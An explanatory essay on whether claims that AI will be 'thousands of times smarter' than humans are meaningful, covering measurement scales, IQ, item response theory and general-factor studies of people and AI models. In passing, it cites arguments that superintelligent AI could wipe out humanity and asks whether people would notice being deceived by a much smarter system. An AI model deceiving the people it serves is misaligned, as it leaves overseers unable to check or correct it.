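# Comparing Levels of Intelligence, and What "a Thousand Times Smarter Than Any Human" Could Mean

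## What "a thousand times smarter" claims, and what kinds of scale exist

Comparing levels of intelligence means judging that one person, animal or machine is more intelligent than another, and sometimes judging by how much. Psychologists have used tests to compare people for more than a century, biologists compare species, and computer scientists compare their programs with one another and with people. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have made bolder comparisons, predicting a system that is thousands or millions of times smarter than any human, or that compares to people as people compare to fish or plants. Such a system is usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Whether these forecasts can be true or false depends on what kind of quantity intelligence is, a question for the theory of measurement.

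### The public claims

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has made several predictions about how many times more intelligent than people AI will become. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported his prediction that within thirty years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. By October 2023 he was comparing AI with all of humanity instead. According to CNN (2023), he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in almost all areas, to be ten times more intelligent than all of humanity put together. In June 2024, in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), a message in SoftBank's annual report, he wrote that AGI would be at most as intelligent as a human genius, while ASI would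 be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans".

At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026, Son still defined ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*. In his written message of the same day, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), he gave no multiple and argued that cognitive capability alone should not define ASI.

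The numbers do not fit together well. If intelligence adds up across people, ten times the total for eight billion people is the intelligence of eighty billion average humans. The AGI Son described in 2023 would then be eight million times smarter than the ASI he described later, although ASI is supposed to be smarter. If intelligence does not add up that way, it is unclear what "ten times the sum total" could have meant.

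In Seoul in December 2025, Son also told South Korea's president that the human brain and the goldfish differ by a factor of 10,000, and that with ASI "we will become fish", according to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. He did not say what the factor measures.

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (that living things and their surroundings regulate the Earth as one system), predicted electronic beings "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us", who would see people as people see plants. The prediction appears in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), which the magazine Nautilus adapted from his book *Novacene*. At least some of the time, Lovelock had a quantity in mind, namely speed. In an interview, Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he expected these beings to think and act about 10,000 times faster than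 humans, and said humans are faster than plants by about the same factor.

At a public debate in Shanghai in 2019, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that human speech carries a few hundred bits per second while a computer can communicate at a terabit per second. For the computer, he said, a conversation with a person "would be like talking to a tree", according to a transcript published by the news site SHINE. The two rates differ by a factor of a few billion, but this is a difference in bandwidth, the amount of information that passes per second, and someone who communicates slowly may still think well.

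Musk based a more recent claim on energy. In June 2026 he wrote that AI running on a millionth of the Sun's power would have "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity", as Business Today (2026) reported. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a millionth of that is 3.8 × 10²⁰. Eight billion human brains, at roughly 20 watts each, run on 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. The AI would therefore have about 2.4 billion times as much power as all human brains combined, far more than Musk's factor of a million. But his claim depends on assuming that intelligence grows in proportion to power, and the arithmetic gives no evidence for that.

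The neuroscientist Dean Burnett complained in *This article is more powerful than the human brain* (2025) that anything can be more powerful than anything else if nobody has to give the specifics. He was responding to a news report that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain". Speed, bandwidth and energy are specific enough for multiples of them to make sense, but multiples of intelligence need a further argument.

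### Smarter, and how many times smarter

There is no generally agreed definition of intelligence, so there is no general test for it either, as Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, pointed out in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*. A working definition is the ability to reach goals and solve problems, including unfamiliar ones, in many kinds of situations.

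The phrase "many kinds of situation" excludes the pocket calculator, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton gave Axios as an example of something far better than people at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics. The definition includes the word "unfamiliar" because stored answers can look like problem-solving. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, would make novelty the deciding criterion and give an AI no credit if it had data from humans solving roughly the same problem. His criterion is stricter than the working definition, which counts familiar problems too. Whether "intelligence" names a single quantity is also disputed, but the discussion of multiples can begin by assuming for now that it does.

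Many public statements about AI and human intelligence rank the two without giving a multiple. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 Musk expected AI "smarter than any human" by the end of that year or the next. *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that AI models were already smarter than top scientists. To support a claim like these, someone has to show who comes out ahead, on which tasks and under what conditions. That can be difficult, but it doesn't require a unit of intelligence, just as people can see who wins a race without a stopwatch.

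Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, also define levels of intelligence without a multiple. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls an AI "smarter-than-human" if it would do better than the most competent people in a fair comparison across a wide range of hard tasks, with a few exceptions allowed. It calls an AI "superintelligent" if no person or group of people could compete with it at all in any practically important domain. The second definition describes a very large gap by the results of contests, whereas Son uses a number.

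"Ten thousand times smarter" can reasonably be taken as a figure of speech for "very much smarter", but Son seems to mean more by it. In his 2024 message he suggested that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of their present level, which is the same factor. The claim about accidents has a clear meaning, whether or not it is true, because accidents can be counted. If road deaths fell by that factor, they would drop from roughly 1.2 million a year worldwide to about 120. But we have no reason to expect that 10,000 times the intelligence would mean one ten-thousandth of the accidents, and no way to tell when a machine has 10,000 times the intelligence.

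### Stevens's scale types

The standard test of whether a multiple makes sense comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kind depends on how far one could change all the numbers without losing the information they carry.

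| Scale | Permissible change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swap any label for any other unused one | Numbers on football shirts | Which things are the same and which differ |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Which has more and which less |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Order, and ratios between differences |
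| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, duration, kelvin | All of these, and ratios between the values themselves |

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, gives talc a 1 and diamond a 10 because each mineral scratches the ones below it. A geologist could renumber diamond as 400 without losing any information, since it would still scratch everything else on the list. The 10-to-1 ratio therefore comes from the choice of numbers and doesn't measure how much harder diamond is than talc.

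Temperature is the more instructive case because it is measured on two kinds of scale. Suppose the morning is at 10 °C and the afternoon at 20 °C. The ratio is 2 in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68, and the ratio is 1.36. Both scales put zero at a convenient point, and moving the zero changes every ratio. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, the lowest temperature that physics allows. The temperatures are then 283.15 and 293.15, so the afternoon is about 3.5 per cent hotter than the morning. This ratio corresponds to a physical difference, since the air in a sealed rigid tank presses on the walls about 3.5 per cent harder in the afternoon. Something twice as hot as 10 °C on the Kelvin scale would be at about 293 °C.

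On a ratio scale, a permissible change turns each value *x* into *ax*, and ratios stay the same because *ax*₁/*ax*₂ = *x*₁/*x*₂. On an interval scale, *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, and the added *b* does not cancel when one value is divided by another. Subtracting one value from another removes *b*, so ratios of differences stay the same. For example, a rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit it is still twice (36 degrees against 18).

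A claim of the form "*n* times smarter" is therefore meaningful only if the multiple stays the same under every permissible change of scale. This requires a scale with a true zero, where there is none of the quantity, and a unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) presents the general principle as Stevens's rule for choosing statistics, which is to use only results that do not depend on the choice between equally legitimate scales, such as inches and centimetres for length.

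Statisticians have criticized Stevens for decades. In the best-known criticism, *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object, among other things, to software that uses his four types to guide the choice of statistical analysis. They may well be right about that, but the dispute is about which calculations help a researcher learn from data. An analyst who averages ordinal scores still has no grounds for calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C.

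Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. He thought psychologists had no need to define zero intelligence, because human attributes, like everyday temperatures, usually lie far above zero compared with how much they vary. That is sensible for comparing people with one another, but a multiple depends on where zero lies. Suppose psychologists had a perfect interval scale, on which the most able adult stood 100 units above the least able. If true zero lay 10,000 units below the least able adult, the most able would be 1 per cent smarter, and a machine a thousand times smarter than the most able would be about ten million units above them, or 100,000 times the whole human range. If true zero lay a tenth of a unit below the least able adult, the most able would already be 1,001 times smarter. Every measured difference between people is identical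 in the two cases, so those differences can't show how many times smarter one person is than another.

If psychologists had an interval scale for intelligence, it would support a different sort of claim, such as that the gap between a machine and the best human is fifty times the gap between the best human and the average one. That ratio would be the same wherever the scale's zero was placed, but forecasters rarely compare gaps this way.

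None of this proves that intelligence cannot have a true zero. People used thermometers for more than a century before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale of temperature in 1848. He needed a theory of heat to do so, because careful thermometer readings alone would not have been enough.

### Logarithmic scales

Because large multiples are awkward to handle, scientists often use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On the decibel scale for sound, every 10 decibels means ten times the power, so a 60-decibel sound has a thousand times the power of a 30-decibel sound, though its number is only twice as large.

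A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, though "ten doublings" sounds more modest. Son's 10,000 is a little over thirteen doublings, a million about twenty, and a billion about thirty. In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, the inventor and futurist noted that thirty exponential steps lead to a billion, and predicted a billionfold increase in human intelligence by the 2040s. The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a millionfold increase by 2045. He had cut the forecast by a factor of a thousand, from thirty doublings to twenty. Later comparisons use "bit" for one such doubling, usually of the amount of search that a problem demands.

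Using logarithms does not solve the problem of lacking a true zero for intelligence. A doubling is a multiple, so ten doublings of intelligence require a true zero and a unit just as a thousandfold increase does. Stevens noted in passing that only values on a ratio scale can properly be put through the kind of logarithm that produces decibels.

A multiple that is right for one quantity can be wrong for a related one, as loudness shows. Stevens had helped to build the sone scale, for which listeners judged how many times louder one tone seemed than another, and he counted it among the rare ratio scales in psychology. On that scale, a sound gets about twice as loud with each 10 decibels. An increase of 30 decibels therefore means a thousand times the power but only about eight times the loudness, so a report of "a thousand times more sound" would be accurate if it meant the loudspeaker's power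 but badly misleading if taken to mean how loud it seemed. Similarly, a thousandfold increase in a machine's computing or energy could increase what it can do by much less than a thousandfold, or for some tasks by more.

So there are two questions. The first is whether any measure of intelligence, or of something close enough to it, has the true zero and the unit that a multiple requires. The second is how a large gap in intelligence would affect what the less intelligent side could still predict and check, what it could get in a negotiation, and whether it would notice being deceived. Answering the second does not require answering the first, because people can lose to a stronger player without knowing how many times stronger the player is.

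## Why IQ and test scores cannot be multiplied

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known number for intelligence, and Son's 2017 forecast used a multiple of it. Psychologists have used the name for two different calculations, and only the older one is a quotient.

### From a quotient to a rank

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon prepared a series of tasks to identify pupils who could not keep up at school. In 1908 they arranged the tasks by age, according to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*. A child who did as well as the average nine-year-old had a mental age of nine. Later testers divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old with a mental age of nine had an IQ of 150, and a five-year-old with a mental age of ten had one of 200.

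A five-year-old with an IQ of 200 on this scale performs like children twice her age. But this makes her twice as intelligent as the average five-year-old only if intelligence grows in proportion to age, and forty-year-olds are not twice as intelligent as twenty-year-olds. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues called Binet scores above a mental age of about 14 arbitrary.

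Mental age was poorly defined even for children. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *The Mental Age Concept* that testers were using two definitions. The mental age for a given performance could be the age at which that performance is average, or the average age of the people who perform that way. These two ages can differ. If the average twelve-year-old scores 50, the children who score 50 will still include bright ten-year-olds and slow fifteen-year-olds, and their average age need not be twelve.

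Today's tests don't use mental age. Psychologists give the test to a large sample of people of the same age, rank the results, and convert each rank to a position on a bell curve (the normal distribution). Each score therefore indicates how rare a result is. By convention, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. If someone does better than a proportion *p* of the population, their IQ is 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with the proportion *p* below it.

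| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

An IQ of 200 would occur once in 76 billion people, and the world has only about eight billion. No test could establish such a score, since a sample of 2,000 people will have about three members above 145 and probably none above 160.

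The ratio of 200 to 100 comes from the choice of 100 as the mean IQ and 15 as the standard deviation. Many personality tests use a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and on that scale the same two people would score about 117 and 50, a ratio of 2.3. An IQ of 0 would mean that someone is as rare at the low end as a person with 200 is at the high end, not that they have no intelligence. If everyone became twice as intelligent overnight, in any sense, the average IQ would be 100 again as soon as psychologists tested a new sample.

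An IQ 1,000 times the average would be 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the rarity of that score would be one in a number with about 9.6 million digits. We could not infer from the score what a machine could do, because IQ is a rank among humans, and nothing can rank higher than above all of them. A machine with an IQ of 50,000 would also outrank every human who has ever lived, so comparing the two machines with humans could not distinguish them.

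### "Half of adult intelligence"

In 1964 the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that children have developed half of their adult intelligence by age four and 80 per cent by eight. If so, a seventeen-year-old would be twice as intelligent as a four-year-old. Hopf (1971), in *Entwicklung der Intelligenz und Reform des Bildungswesens*, traced how Bloom arrived at the figure.

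Bloom used a study by Nancy Bayley, who had tested the same children repeatedly as they grew up. Their scores at four and at seventeen correlated at 0.71. Bloom squared this, got 0.50, and took it as the share of intelligence already developed by age four. But a squared correlation measures how well the differences among children at four predict the differences among them at seventeen. If every child's ability grew exactly tenfold between those ages, the correlation would be perfect, and Bloom's method would imply that intelligence was fully developed at four.

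Bloom had taken the method from studies of height, which is measured from zero at the floor in centimetres that are the same size all the way up. Hopf wrote that using an intelligence test is like measuring height from the knee or the hip, depending on the test. He also doubted the units, because nobody can assume that the difference between IQ 70 and 80 equals the difference between 100 and 110. Bayley herself had warned in *Consistency and Variability in the Growth of Intelligence* (1949) that scores on different tests vary partly because of how psychologists standardize them.

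The halfway age depended on the test. With a different test at eighteen, it was about seven in Bayley's data and about ten in another long-term study. Hopf calculated that Bloom's own attempt to build a scale with a zero would have given eight and a half. For separate abilities, the halfway age ranged from about seven for perceptual speed to thirteen for finding words quickly. By then, a German education minister had already cited Bloom to argue that waiting until after fifteen to choose a child's educational path was scientifically outdated.

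### Thurstone's zero and Thorndike's

When his own scale failed, Bloom relied on work from the 1920s by two groups of psychologists who had tried to find a zero point for intelligence.

In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, Thurstone (1925) used the Binet results of 3,000 London schoolchildren and assumed that intelligence at each age follows a bell curve. An item that 16 per cent of seven-year-olds pass then lies one standard deviation above their mean, and if half of nine-year-olds pass it, it lies at the nine-year-olds' mean. With enough shared items, he could place the curves for all ages on one scale and compare their widths. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone (1927) argued that the spread within an age group cannot serve as a unit, since it changes from one age to another.

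In 1928 he used that changing spread to look for the zero. The spread grew with the average score, roughly in a straight line, so he extended the trend down to the point where the spread would vanish and called that point absolute zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seven-year-olds average 5 on the common line with a spread of 1, and fourteen-year-olds average 11 with a spread of 2. The spread shrinks by 1 for every 6 points, so it vanishes at −1. Measured from there, the averages are 6 and 12, which makes fourteen-year-olds twice as intelligent as seven-year-olds.

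If Thurstone had applied the procedure to the Binet test as he had to his other tests, it would have placed zero intelligence several years before birth. According to Hopf, he avoided this result by changing the course of the extrapolated curve, and was openly uneasy about it. The method also has a deeper problem that better data would not fix. It locates the point where people stop differing from one another, but the members of a group can be equally intelligent without having zero intelligence. For example, a thousand copies of one chess program would show no spread in ability, though all of them can play chess.

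Edward Thorndike and his team at Columbia University built their scale from tasks in sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and following directions. They estimated the distance between levels of difficulty from how many people failed at each, and relied partly on a consensus of judges to place the zero. Adults with a mental age of four scored about 26, and adults with a mental age of six and a half scored about 30. The second group was 1.15 times as intelligent as the first on this scale, but 1.63 times by mental age. The team's chart of a sample that included university students stops at 46, so the best student in it was less than 1.8 times as intelligent on this scale as an adult with a mental age of four.

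They also considered counting tasks, and a count has a true zero. They called the total number of tasks a person can do the "area" of that person's intellect. When they assumed 40 tasks at every level of difficulty, areas in their sample ran from 1,063 to 1,760, a ratio of about 1.7. But if there are many more hard tasks than easy ones, the ratio is much larger, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how many tasks there were at each level. To count them, one would first have to decide what counts as a separate task, and the ratio would depend on that decision.

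### The Rasch model and item response theory

Modern test designers mostly start from the single question. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the probability that a particular person answers a particular item correctly. The simplest is the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and the probability of success is

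*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − θ)).

When ability equals difficulty, *P* is one half. *P* depends only on the difference between θ and *b*, so adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero of θ is therefore arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

One can get a multiple out of the model by using odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The formula then becomes odds = *e*^θ / *e*^*b*. When we compare two people on the same item, *e*^*b* cancels. Take Ann, with an ability of 2, and Ben, with an ability of 0:

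| Item difficulty | Ben succeeds | Ann succeeds | Ben's odds | Ann's odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 20.1 | 148.4 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.050 | 0.368 | 7.4 |

Ann's odds of answering correctly are *e*², or about 7.4, times Ben's on every item. The quantity *e*^θ also has a meaningful zero, at which a person has no chance of answering any item correctly. If the model fits, this is a genuine ratio, and probably the best candidate for a multiple that mental testing has produced.

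I think it would still be a mistake to call Ann 7.4 times as intelligent.

One reason is that the multiple depends on what we call an item. Suppose the tester gives questions of difficulty 0 in sets of three and counts a set as passed if at least two answers are right. Ben still passes half the time, but Ann now passes 96 per cent of the time. Her odds are now about 24 times his, although neither person's ability has changed. Many item response models also multiply θ − *b* by a number specific to each item, because some items separate strong from weak candidates more sharply than others. Ann's odds are then 2.7 times Ben's on an item where that number is one half and about 55 times his where it is 2, so no single multiple describes her advantage.

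Large factors are also easy to find. If Ben gets half of a set of questions right, someone with a thousand times his odds of answering correctly gets 99.9 per cent right. An accountant may well have that advantage over a nine-year-old in two-digit multiplication, though both are well within the ordinary human range. If Ben gets a harder question right once in a million tries, someone with the same advantage gets it right once in a thousand. "A thousand times the odds" describes performance on one set of items.

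Strangely, the model can measure the distance between Ann and Ben only because chance sometimes makes them fail easy items and pass hard ones. Without chance, each person would pass every item up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, and the results would show only the order of people's abilities, not the distances between them.

### Reaction time

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted a measure of mental ability that did not depend on ranking people. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), he argued for timing people's responses to very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. These responses seldom take more than a second or two, and they are measured in milliseconds, which form what he called "a true ratio scale". He held that reaction times are related to the general factor (the statistical factor that links scores on different mental tests) and are closer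 to biology than test scores are. As evidence, he cited a large study in which reaction time predicted people's age at death better than IQ did.

Someone who responds in 300 milliseconds is twice as fast as someone who needs 600. But reaction time has its zero at the wrong end for measuring intelligence, because a time of zero would mean an instant response, not an absence of ability. Converting times into speeds fixes this, but a ratio of speeds is still not a ratio of intelligence. A car's crash sensor isn't ten times smarter than a person, even though it triggers the airbag at least ten times faster than a person can press a button.

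A ratio of speeds would carry over to intelligence only if intelligence were proportional to speed. In the 1920s, Thorndike and colleagues compared people's speed at easy problems with the hardest level they could manage. The correlations were mostly around 0.4 to 0.5, which they judged much too low to use speed as a measure of intellect. Their problems were harder than Jensen's button presses, so this result does not refute him, but it does suggest that fast thinkers and people who can solve hard problems are often different people.

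### Are mental abilities quantities at all?

All of these attempts assume that there is an amount of ability to measure. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that nobody has established this. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) distinguished the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the task of building an instrument to estimate how much of it there is. In his view, psychologists built the instruments without completing the scientific task, and Stevens's broad definition of measurement helped them overlook the omission.

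Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, went further and called the field of mental testing pathological, because researchers had accepted the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing it, and had then ignored that failure. *Thorndike’s Credo* traces this belief to Thorndike's 1918 slogan that whatever exists "exists in some amount and can be measured". On this account, the mistake is to infer that because people can be ranked, there must be a quantity behind the ranking.

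Length passes the test because two rods laid end to end have the sum of their lengths, but two people with an IQ of 100 do not combine into one with an IQ of 200. In 1964, however, Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out an indirect test, additive conjoint measurement, which Michell wanted psychologists to use. It checks whether ability and the easiness of an item combine as if they were added, using only the order of the results. The first condition is that stronger groups do better on every item and easier items are easier for every group. The invented success rates below meet that condition.

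| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pupils | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Average pupils | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Strong pupils | 45% | 55% | 70% |

They fail a further condition, known as double cancellation. Weak pupils do better on the medium item (30%) than average pupils do on the hard one (25%), so the step from hard to medium must be worth more than the step from weak to average. Average pupils do better on the easy item (60%) than strong pupils do on the medium one (55%), so the step from medium to easy must be worth more than the step from average to strong. Together, these imply that weak pupils should do better on the easy item than strong pupils do on the hard one. But they do worse (40% against 45%), so no numbers for ability and easiness can be added to give the order of scores in this table. A full proof of additivity also needs a few technical conditions,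 such as that no difference in ability is infinitely large compared with another.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh of the University of Amsterdam defended their field in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They conceded that the criticism applies to classical test theory, the older approach based on total scores, but thought it largely irrelevant to item response models. Those models include probability because real answers contain error, which a test of strict order cannot handle. Borsboom and Mellenbergh have a point, because with 100 pupils in each group, the five-point gap that spoils the table above could easily be luck. They also argued that nobody can test the hypothesis of quantity separately from the rest of a model.

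In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) answered that his charge of pathological science was against psychometricians, not models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. He seems to be right that using a model that assumes a quantity is different from finding out whether there is one. That difference doesn't settle whether the field is pathological, and a test can predict school results well even if no one has found out whether it measures a quantity.

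The outcome of this debate hardly matters for multiples, however. Even if mental abilities passed every conjoint test, psychologists would have an interval scale, whose zero and unit are both arbitrary. They could turn differences into ratios by exponentiating the scores, as with Ann and Ben, but doubling the scores first would square every ratio, and halving them would take its square root. The order of the results would fit "7.4 times", "55 times" and "2.7 times" equally well.

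### "Twice as clever"

People say that one person is twice as clever as another, and listeners don't find it meaningless. Linguists have used measurement theory to explain such phrases. Sassoon's *Measurement theory in linguistics* proposes that different adjectives go with different types of measure, which would explain why only some accept units. We say "two metres tall", but we have no unit to put before "clever". We can also say that a table is longer than it is wide, because both are lengths, whereas "she is cleverer than she is tall" sounds like a joke.

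Whether "twice as" sounds natural with an adjective is only a rough guide to whether the underlying scale supports multiplication. Sassoon's *The Degree Functions of Negative Adjectives* notes that "twice as tall" sounds fine and "twice as short" sounds odd, although both describe height, which has a true zero. "Twice as good" is acceptable English even though goodness has no unit.

Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, notes that "twice as good" sounds natural but precise figures such as "1.38 times as good" sound odd. He concludes that "good" has a "round" ratio scale, stronger than an interval scale and weaker than a true ratio scale. The same seems to be true of "clever". "Twice as clever as his brother" sounds natural and "1.38 times as clever" does not, whereas "1.38 times as tall" is acceptable, if overly precise. Forecasts of superintelligence also use round numbers, and it is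 hard to think of evidence that would lead a forecaster to change 10,000 to 13,800.

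## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many

An IQ test combines results on vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and puzzles into one score. This makes sense for people because these abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who knows many words is usually better than average at arithmetic too. Whether one score could also rank a person against a machine depends on why the abilities are correlated in people, and on whether they are still correlated outside our species.

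### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The correlation between two tests is 1 if one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 if it does not help predict the other. When 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 cognitive tests, all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, according to *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*.

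The general factor, or *g*, summarizes this pattern. One common way to find it is to look for the weighted total of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among the people tested. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, that total captures a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. With 11 tests and correlations of 0.4, the share is 5/11, or 45 per cent. So a single number can capture almost half the variation in a group's scores even when each test predicts only 16 per cent of the variation in any other.

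Real figures are close to this. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) drew on 97 samples with 52,340 people, and the first factor explained an average of 45.9 per cent of the variation, about as much as in Western samples. The share depends on the tests. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* reports only 31.8 per cent for nine tests in that large British health study. Reaction time was among the poorest measures of the factor there, which counts against Jensen's hope of measuring ability by timing simple responses.

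The ranking of people is much more stable than the share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* acknowledges that nobody has established why scores on different tests correlate. Spearman suggested that all tests draw on a kind of mental energy. On a rival theory, each test uses many small mental processes, and any two tests correlate because they share some of them. On another, abilities help each other grow, as when reading improves vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If either rival theory is right, *g* is a useful summary, like a price index, but it doesn't measure any single thing in the head.

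The general factor also describes differences between people, and a single person's mind can be organized differently. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* followed 101 young adults who did the same nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The general factor was much weaker in each person's day-to-day variation than in the differences between people, and the pattern varied from person to person.

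A general factor found in one species may not let us rank others. People with long arms usually have long legs, so a general factor of limb length would describe people quite well. But we could not use it to rank a gibbon, which has long arms and short legs, against a kangaroo, which has short arms and long legs. The correlation in people comes from the way human bodies grow. Mental abilities may correlate in people for a similar reason, and a machine that acquires its abilities in another way need not show the same pattern.

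### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have looked for a general factor among AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this for 591 language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between the 12 tests in that study was 0.73, and that a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation.

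Newer figures are higher. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard of 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. The 12 benchmarks ranged from scientific knowledge to paid professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75 per cent for 156 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that even on tests of creativity, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models.

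On these numbers, AI models have a stronger general factor than people do. Much of this may be because researchers compare old models with new ones. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so newer models do better than older ones at almost everything. A sample of people aged three to twenty would also show a very large general factor, mostly due to age. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping data and that companies work to raise their models' scores on known benchmarks.

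When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, though, the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 points. Krakauer instead compared models from the same period. The first component's share was 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason step by step, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

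The reason the scores rise together also matters. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on every task, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component of the scores. This component separated Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were good at multi-step computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from several OpenAI models of the time.

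Zhu also found slightly more than one dimension. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation in scores on a benchmark of professional or multi-step work, while three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors' advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

None of these studies ranks a model against a person. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the systems it tested had similar strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in overall level. They all did relatively well on factual memory and language, and relatively badly on planning and on keeping track of objects out of sight. One number can rank such systems quite well because they are strong and weak in the same areas.

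People and AI models have different strengths. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put both on one scale in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), but most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index cannot rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. For its one-dimensional version, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. It then fitted a statistical model with four separate abilities and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models.

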